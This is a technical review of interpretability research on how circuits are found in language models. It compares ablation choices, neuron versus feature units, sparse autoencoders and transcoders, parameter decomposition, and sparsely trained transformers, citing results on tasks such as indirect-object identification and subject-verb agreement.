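Chen and colleagues conclude that the three edges are indispensable to IOI only because the task combines two kinds of prompt. Removing the edges from the discovered circuits lowers average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search barred from using them found no circuit above 80% accuracy. But when the researchers split the prompts by template into two groups and searched each separately, they again found sparse, working circuits, without any of the three edges.

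The split also makes the task easier. The answer is always the first name in one template ("Jason and Dustin found a necklace. Dustin gave it to") and always the second in the other ("Brian and Justin had an argument. Brian said to"). A circuit for one template can therefore get every prompt right by using position, without detecting which name is repeated. Ruling this out would require testing each circuit on the opposite template.

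Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) give independent evidence, in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, that IOI covers more than one computation. They made seven variants of the task that differed in features such as wording and the number of people, found a circuit for each, and tested it on other variants in the same group. Across three models, they compared 21 pairs of variants. The circuits transferred in both directions for three pairs, in one direction for 14, and in neither for four. So splitting the task can be legitimate, but it doesn't make the circuits for each part equivalent to a circuit for the whole.

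### How much freedom the measure leaves

Most of Chen and colleagues' results combine zero ablation with a lenient score, on which a circuit succeeds if it ranks the right name above one wrong name. It can do this while predicting something else entirely. Their own comparisons suggest how much these choices matter on IOI:

| Search | Edges in every run | Average circuit | Share of average circuit |
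|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, task loss | 35 | 320 | 11% |
| Edge Pruning, full output distribution | 226 | 499 | 45% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 302 | 2,195 | 14% |
| ACDC, resample ablation | 174 | 353 | 49% |

The ACDC runs differ only in the order in which they test heads within a layer. With either method, the stricter or more natural setting raises the stable share of the circuit from about an eighth to nearly half.

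Chen and colleagues suggest that the stability under full-distribution matching is only apparent, because the search has to keep edges that affect the output in ways unrelated to the task. This is partly fair, since some of the 226 edges may help the model predict that a name comes next without helping it choose the name. But circuits that get the answer in ways the model doesn't will also pass a measure that ignores most of the output. Even under the stricter measure, half of each circuit varies between runs, so circuits aren't unique under any of these settings.

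### Many circuits with one computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret this variety in the opposite way. They suspected that circuits can look specialised even when they compute the same thing. In their main task, the model had to copy from a repeated sequence, predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They built one set of prompts from words in each of four frequency bands, plus a mixed set, and ran ACDC three times on each set.

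Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from repeated runs on the same band. In Pythia-1.4b, for example, the average overlap was 37% between bands and 39% within a band. But the differences had little to do with the bands. Adding the edges found for only one band to the edges common to all five conditions improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on the band the edges came from.

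Requiring an edge to appear in every condition also makes the common core look weaker than it is. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges present in all five conditions recovered only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy, while those present in at least three recovered nearly all of it. The same problem affects the 20 IOI circuits. If each run has a 90% chance of including an important edge, the chance that all 20 include it is only 12%. Counting the edges found in most runs would be a fairer test of whether the circuits have a common core.

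Source-level evaluation, the looser convention for scoring circuits, can hide such differences completely. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the strict core in Pythia-1.4b had 97% accuracy under this convention, but about 12% when they kept only the selected edges. Source-level evaluation restored the missing edges because their source components had another edge in the core.

Source-level scoring would also have obscured the result in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Each of its two IOI circuits touches around 70% of the model's nodes, so keeping all those nodes' outgoing edges would restore much of the network. Chen and colleagues scored their circuits by edge, so this inflation can't explain the circuits' high accuracies.

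A test that finds no specialisation is convincing only if it can detect specialisation where it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that copying needed attention heads and the table needed MLPs. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked on each other's data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore distinguish two mechanisms, at least when they use largely separate components.

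The researchers list three possible reasons the circuits differ: the search is unstable, one mechanism contains several adequate subgraphs, or the model has separate routes. Their evidence supports the first two and leaves the third open. Removing a single copying circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest, which is hard to reconcile with a complete, independent second route.

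But resample ablation also sends misleading signals through the removed edges, and these could disrupt a second route that would otherwise work. The alternative interventions don't resolve this problem. Under zero ablation, the models with more than 160 million parameters performed close to chance on the copying task, so there was little performance left to compare.

### One circuit with several computations

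A single circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model reads which object is in each box and must name the contents of one box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for each task failed on the other task's prompts. But a single search on the mixture returned a circuit of the same size with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding. The separate circuits scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks.

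Fifteen percent of its edges came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the binding circuit, 28% from both and 2% from neither. A researcher could not have told from the faithfulness scores that the dataset contained two tasks.

The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs of task variants in three models, and the circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

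Edge overlap poorly predicted whether a circuit would work on another circuit's prompts. Median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for pairs that transferred one way and 45% for pairs that didn't transfer. The number of circuits a search returns therefore isn't a count of mechanisms. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative than comparing their edges.

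### Whether circuits recur, and whether they belong to a task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) propose two further checks. A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than on other tasks. They studied six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components by attribution score as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contained every component that appeared in at least half of the $C_i$.

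They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

For specificity, they compared the accuracy lost on a task when they removed its own circuit with the average loss when they removed another task's circuit. The median reuse and the average gap in accuracy, using EAP-IG scores, were:

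| Unit | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers are stable, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP layers. A necessity test on such a circuit may mostly detect layers that are necessary for every task.

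Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits and removed only the components unique to addition, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

The scoring method affected which components ended up in a circuit more than the task did. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching, another fast attribution method, overlapped by 23%, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Two published circuits may therefore differ only because different methods produced them.

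The low reuse of neurons has at least two explanations. Different examples may depend on different neurons, which is plausible for science questions that require different facts. Alternatively, each example may use very many neurons with nearly equal scores, so that small fluctuations determine which ones make the top 10%. Comparing the top neurons across rewordings of a single question would help distinguish these explanations. If the top neurons changed as much between rewordings as between different questions, the ranking would be almost arbitrary among neurons that contribute about equally.

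## Whether other units or sparser training make a mechanism sparse

The number of components a behaviour needs depends on what counts as a component. Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP layers hardly changed between examples, while circuits of single neurons had little in common across them. Conversely, a mechanism that looks spread out when researchers ablate whole layers may consist of very few neurons, or of one learned feature that no single neuron represents. Some researchers have trained models to use fewer connections instead of changing the unit.

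### One signal counted four ways

Suppose a model's residual stream has four dimensions, and the model marks a subject as plural by moving the stream along the direction $p = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. In each of ten layers, one neuron fires on plural subjects and writes $0.3p$, so the layer's output is $(0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15)$. The ten layers together write $3p$. A later head reads the signal by taking the dot product with $p$, which gives 3.

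| Unit | Number involved | Share of the signal in each |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layers | 10 | 10% |
| Coordinates of the layers' outputs | 40 | 2.5% |
| Neurons | 10 | 10% |
| A feature that can write to many layers | 1 | 100% |

All four rows describe the same computation. With 4,096 dimensions instead of four, there would be 40,960 output coordinates with about 0.002% of the signal each, and almost any threshold would discard them all. Ten neurons are a far smaller part of the model than ten layers, because each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. Researchers have to train a separate network to find the feature in the last row, because it isn't a part of the model.

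### Two hundred neurons for agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such units in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". They ranked the units by attribution score, kept the top $k$, and set all other units of the same kind to their averages. They also ran the removal test for completeness.

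Circuits of MLP activations (one number per neuron) were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, the units used in earlier comparisons. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which favours aligning useful signals with individual neurons during training. Nothing comparable favours alignment with the output coordinates.

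Arora and colleagues also got smaller circuits when they replaced integrated gradients, the averaging method behind EAP-IG, with relevance patching (RelP). RelP treats part of each nonlinearity as a constant. Llama's MLP layers use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ at its current value. At $x=2$ the function equals 1.76. RelP gives exactly this value, while multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient gives 2.18.

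With RelP, about 200 neurons, or around 0.04% of the model's MLP neurons, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, since Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position. Even a set this small can include neurons from many layers, so the result is compatible with ablating any one layer having a small effect.

These 200 neurons come close to being a critical set with the attention heads intact, since the test ablated only MLP neurons. The connections between neurons are much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

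### Eighteen neurons and one head

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) describe an even smaller agreement circuit in Pythia-1B. It has ten neurons at the subject that carry its grammatical number forward, one head (L13H7) that moves this information to the end of the prompt, and eight neurons there that affect the choice of verb. The team selected 21 candidate neurons, partly with RelP and partly by hand, and dropped three that made little difference.

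Their measures differ slightly from faithfulness and completeness. Let $G$ be the average log-probability advantage of the right verb form on a prompt such as "The key to the cabinet". Let $G_{\text{avg}}$ be its value after mean-ablating the circuit, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ its value after giving the circuit the activations from "The keys to the cabinet". If $G'$ is the intact model's value on that second prompt, scored for the same two verb forms, then

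$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G'}$$

In the intact model, $G$ is 3.48 and $G'$ is −3.48. Ablating the circuit lowers $G$ to 0.76, and swapping its activations lowers it to −2.29, which gives scores of 78% and 83%. The scores for smaller and larger sets show where most of the effect comes from:

| Set of components | Necessity | Sufficiency |
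|---|---|---|
| Head L13H7 alone | 67% | 68% |
| One direction in that head's output | 71% | 71% |
| The head and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| The head and every neuron in the chosen layers and positions | 83% | 88% |

The head is a bottleneck, and one direction in its output has a slightly larger effect than the whole head. Adding the 18 neurons raises the scores by only 11 and 15 points. The swap also tests something different from running the circuit alone, because the circuit has to outweigh any number signal elsewhere in the model, while the rest of the model still does everything else needed to predict a verb.

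Yao and colleagues don't regard the circuit as the complete mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number. The researchers left out the first MLP layer at the subject because ablating it damaged the model in general, and they suspect that it constructs the number signal. If so, the 18 neurons explain how the model transports that signal but not how it computes it. The circuit still generalises to 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, with scores of 73% and 82%.

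The number of neurons a behaviour depends on can also change during training while the behaviour stays almost the same. Pythia-1B reached 99% accuracy on agreement within the first 2% of training and ended at 94.8%, while the main route moved from two heads in layer 15 to L13H7. Yao and colleagues counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject it took for necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. This number generally fell after the model had learned the task, both in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M, although it rose again in two runs after sudden spikes in the training loss.

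### Learned features and what they leave out

A signal may not line up with single neurons. If twenty neurons in each layer had shared the work in the plural example, there would be 200 neurons to find but still only one direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a learned direction (a feature) and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero while making the error $\varepsilon$ small.

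An SAE's reconstruction error can contain a large share of a distributed mechanism. Suppose an activation has one direction with strength 2 and forty perpendicular directions with strength 0.1 each. An SAE that captures only the strong direction reproduces 91% of the activation by the usual measure, squared length, since $4/4.4 \approx 0.91$. But if a later component adds all 41 strengths, the weak directions left in the error supply 4 of the total of 6, so the SAE reproduces only a third of the activation's effect.

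When Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features, they let the SAE's error enter a circuit as a node if its attribution score was high enough. This keeps the missing information in the test, but one error node can contain any number of small signals, so the node count understates how many signals the circuit uses. Neurons need no error node because together they reproduce the layer's output exactly. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons chosen with RelP were about as small as circuits of SAE features.

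Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so they approximate the layer's computation instead of describing its result. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 10 million features for an 18-layer model at Anthropic. When they replaced the model's MLP layers with it, the top prediction stayed the same on only half of their test prompts.

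To study a single prompt, researchers add the errors back and hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because the errors supply whatever the features miss. In the resulting attribution graph, edges show how much each feature contributes to later ones. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so an explanation can't be traced back past them. In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graphs also don't show why a head attends where it does.

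Cross-layer features can also hide the fact that a mechanism is spread over several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph's causal structure differs from the model's. In the plural example, one cross-layer feature could write all ten contributions of $0.3p$. The graph would then have a single node whether or not ten layers of the original model each contributed a tenth of the total.

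### Pruning a graph of features

Even with sparse features, an attribution graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They calculate each node's influence on the output along all paths, and a threshold determines how much of the total influence the retained nodes must hold. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph changed as follows:

| Threshold | Nodes kept | Share of important inputs explained |
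|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 137 | 83% |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 27 | 58% |

The last column counts both errors and pruned nodes as unexplained. (Ameisen and colleagues call it completeness, but it has nothing to do with removing a circuit.)

The first 27 nodes explain about two percentage points each on average, while the last 99 explain about 0.04 each. Because a small core of nodes explains much more per node than the long tail, "27 nodes" and "236 nodes" are both fair descriptions of the same computation. If forty nodes contributed equally, a plot of the total explained against the number of nodes would be a straight line. Reporting this whole curve would be more informative than reporting only the graph at the default setting.

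Grouping features simplifies the graphs further. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the published diagram has two main paths, one from the athlete's name and one from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing the group of features at either source strongly reduced the logit for "basketball" and had less effect on the other group, which supports the idea that the paths are parallel. But the single box for Michael Jordan contains features for "Michael", for the full name, for other celebrities and for apparently unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues describe what happens at the name as a complex set of mechanisms. The athlete-sport study had failed to explain this same part of recall neuron by neuron.

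### Removing weights in any combination

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided up a model's weights instead of its activations. They wrote each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Part $c$ measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is in its input and writes that much of $u_c$. A second network estimates the part's importance $g_c$ at each token, from 0 to 1. Training then replaces the matrix with

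$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

and requires the output to stay nearly the same. A part with $g_c=0$ may be fully on, fully off or anything in between, in any combination with the other unimportant parts. Nobody can test every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues use random ones together with ones that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible.

This rule is much stricter than switching off everything outside a circuit at once. Suppose part A adds 2 to the right answer's logit and part B subtracts 2. Removing both has no effect, so an ordinary search may leave both out. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 2, so both are important under the stricter rule.

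The decomposition used about 10,000 parts in total and an average of 205 per token. Many parts of the attention matrices spanned several heads. For example, attending to the previous token was spread across heads but could be described with a few parts of the weights.

In one test, the model had to continue "The princess lost" with "her", to which the intact model gives a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of six parts by switching everything else off, and one of 150 parts by using random and harmful combinations:

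| Setting of the other parts | Six-part circuit | 150-part circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Strengths chosen to do harm | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

On its own, the six-part circuit predicts "her" more confidently than the whole model does. This is a reason to doubt the circuit, since it omits whatever makes the model less certain. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six parts favour the right word but don't suppress the routes to other words. They suspect that many published circuits have the same problem, because most searches test only one setting of the excluded components.

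But 150 may be too many, because an optimiser can combine tiny, accidental effects of parts that do almost nothing in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count those parts as important, but they have no general rule for how harmful the combinations should be. The full decomposition also fails against a stronger search. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation but 25.3 after 160. The size of the circuit therefore depends on the strength of the search, much as it depends on a threshold in other methods.

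The rule doesn't reveal backups either. If A and B can each supply the answer, marking A as important and B as unimportant satisfies the rule, because every allowed combination includes A. Finding B still requires removing A first.

### Training a model to be sparse

Another approach is to train models that are easier to explain than dense ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

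At equal pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one. Ablating only the circuit also severely damaged the sparse model's performance. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a single nonzero weight. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a head copies the result to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* extends this analysis to single weights.

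That 2026 paper found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of dense models.

At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser worsens the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models to match the capabilities of the best dense ones.

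In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) started from existing models instead. They gave every attention connection between two tokens an on-off gate, then trained the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its loss near the original value. In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the gates stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open.

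On a prompt that requires copying a letter from an earlier sequence, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. On the other tasks, the original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones. But Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by their individual effects, so 61 is only an upper limit on the number the original needs. If several heads can replace one another, a joint search might find a smaller set.

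Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restricted neurons rather than weights or attention. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only the eight most active can fire at any token. In 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached 95% of the full model's probability for the next word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. These circuits are for individual predictions, so they may be smaller than a circuit for a whole task.

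### From the sparse model back to the dense one

A small circuit in a retrained model shows that the behaviour doesn't require a large circuit, but the original model may still have used one, because retraining may have changed which components produce the behaviour. The nine heads in the sparse GPT-2 may have been the core of the original mechanism, or they may have acquired the functions of other heads when the gates closed. Keeping only those nine heads in the original GPT-2 would help to decide between the two.

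Gao and colleagues have some evidence that a sparse circuit can be informative about dense models. Whether their sparse model closes a nested list depends on a signal for open brackets averaged over all the preceding tokens, so a longer list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Longer lists did cause mistakes, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This shared weakness is good evidence that the models use a similar strategy, but the dense models could still spread it over many more components.

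A more direct approach is to train the sparse model to match a particular dense one. Gao and colleagues add "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. They train the pair so that a forward pass can start in one model, switch to the other, and still give nearly the dense model's output. This pushes the sparse model to match the dense model's intermediate activations as well as its output. The results are preliminary, and two models can still compute a layer differently even when their activations agree before and after it.

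Korznikov and colleagues worked in the other direction, training a dense MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers, which had 8,192. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the average activity associated with it. Each dense neuron was associated with about 150 sparse ones. So a computation that uses one neuron in the sparse layer can use about 20 in the dense layer, all of which are also used in other computations. The count is rough because other sparse neurons are active at the same time and contribute to the same averages.

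Korznikov and colleagues also used the known neurons to check learned features. They trained a transcoder and an SAE on the sparse layer and gave both the correct number of features. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest learned one was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. Even 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. There is little reason to expect a better match in an ordinary model, where nobody knows the correct number of features or whether a sparse description exists.

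### From grammar to facts

None of these sparse models is a good test of factual recall. Gao and colleagues used tasks about Python code, each with two possible answers. Draye and colleagues made attention sparse but left the MLP layers dense, and tracing experiments suggest that much of factual recall happens in those layers. Korznikov and colleagues say that world knowledge is beyond the scale of their model.

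Agreement is also unusually well suited to a sparse mechanism, because the model only has to track whether a noun is singular or plural, and the same rule works for almost every noun. One direction in one attention head can carry most of that distinction. Individual facts, such as which sport each athlete plays, don't follow a general rule.

Arora and colleagues provide the closest evidence on facts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. From these they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

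These interventions show that the 257 neurons influence the answer, but they don't test whether those neurons would be enough alone. Arora and colleagues also selected only neurons that each supplied at least 0.5% of the total logit they were explaining, which would have left out smaller contributions, however large their total.

In the study's most striking single-neuron result, Arora and colleagues switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions by rescaling one neuron in layer 23. Because the neuron has this effect for many states, it probably helps select the kind of answer, as the relation heads in Pythia do, and may not store any fact.

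Even if single facts have small circuits, the mechanism for recall as a whole could be very large. If each fact used 250 neurons and different facts used mostly different ones, a circuit for thousands of facts could include much of the network. By contrast, in the constructed memories that Garcia and colleagues describe, every neuron helps with every fact, and even one fact needs a sizeable share of the layer. The test that Arora and colleagues used for agreement could distinguish these cases. Researchers would keep the top few hundred neurons for a single fact, set the other MLP neurons to their averages, and check whether the model still answers new wordings of the question correctly.
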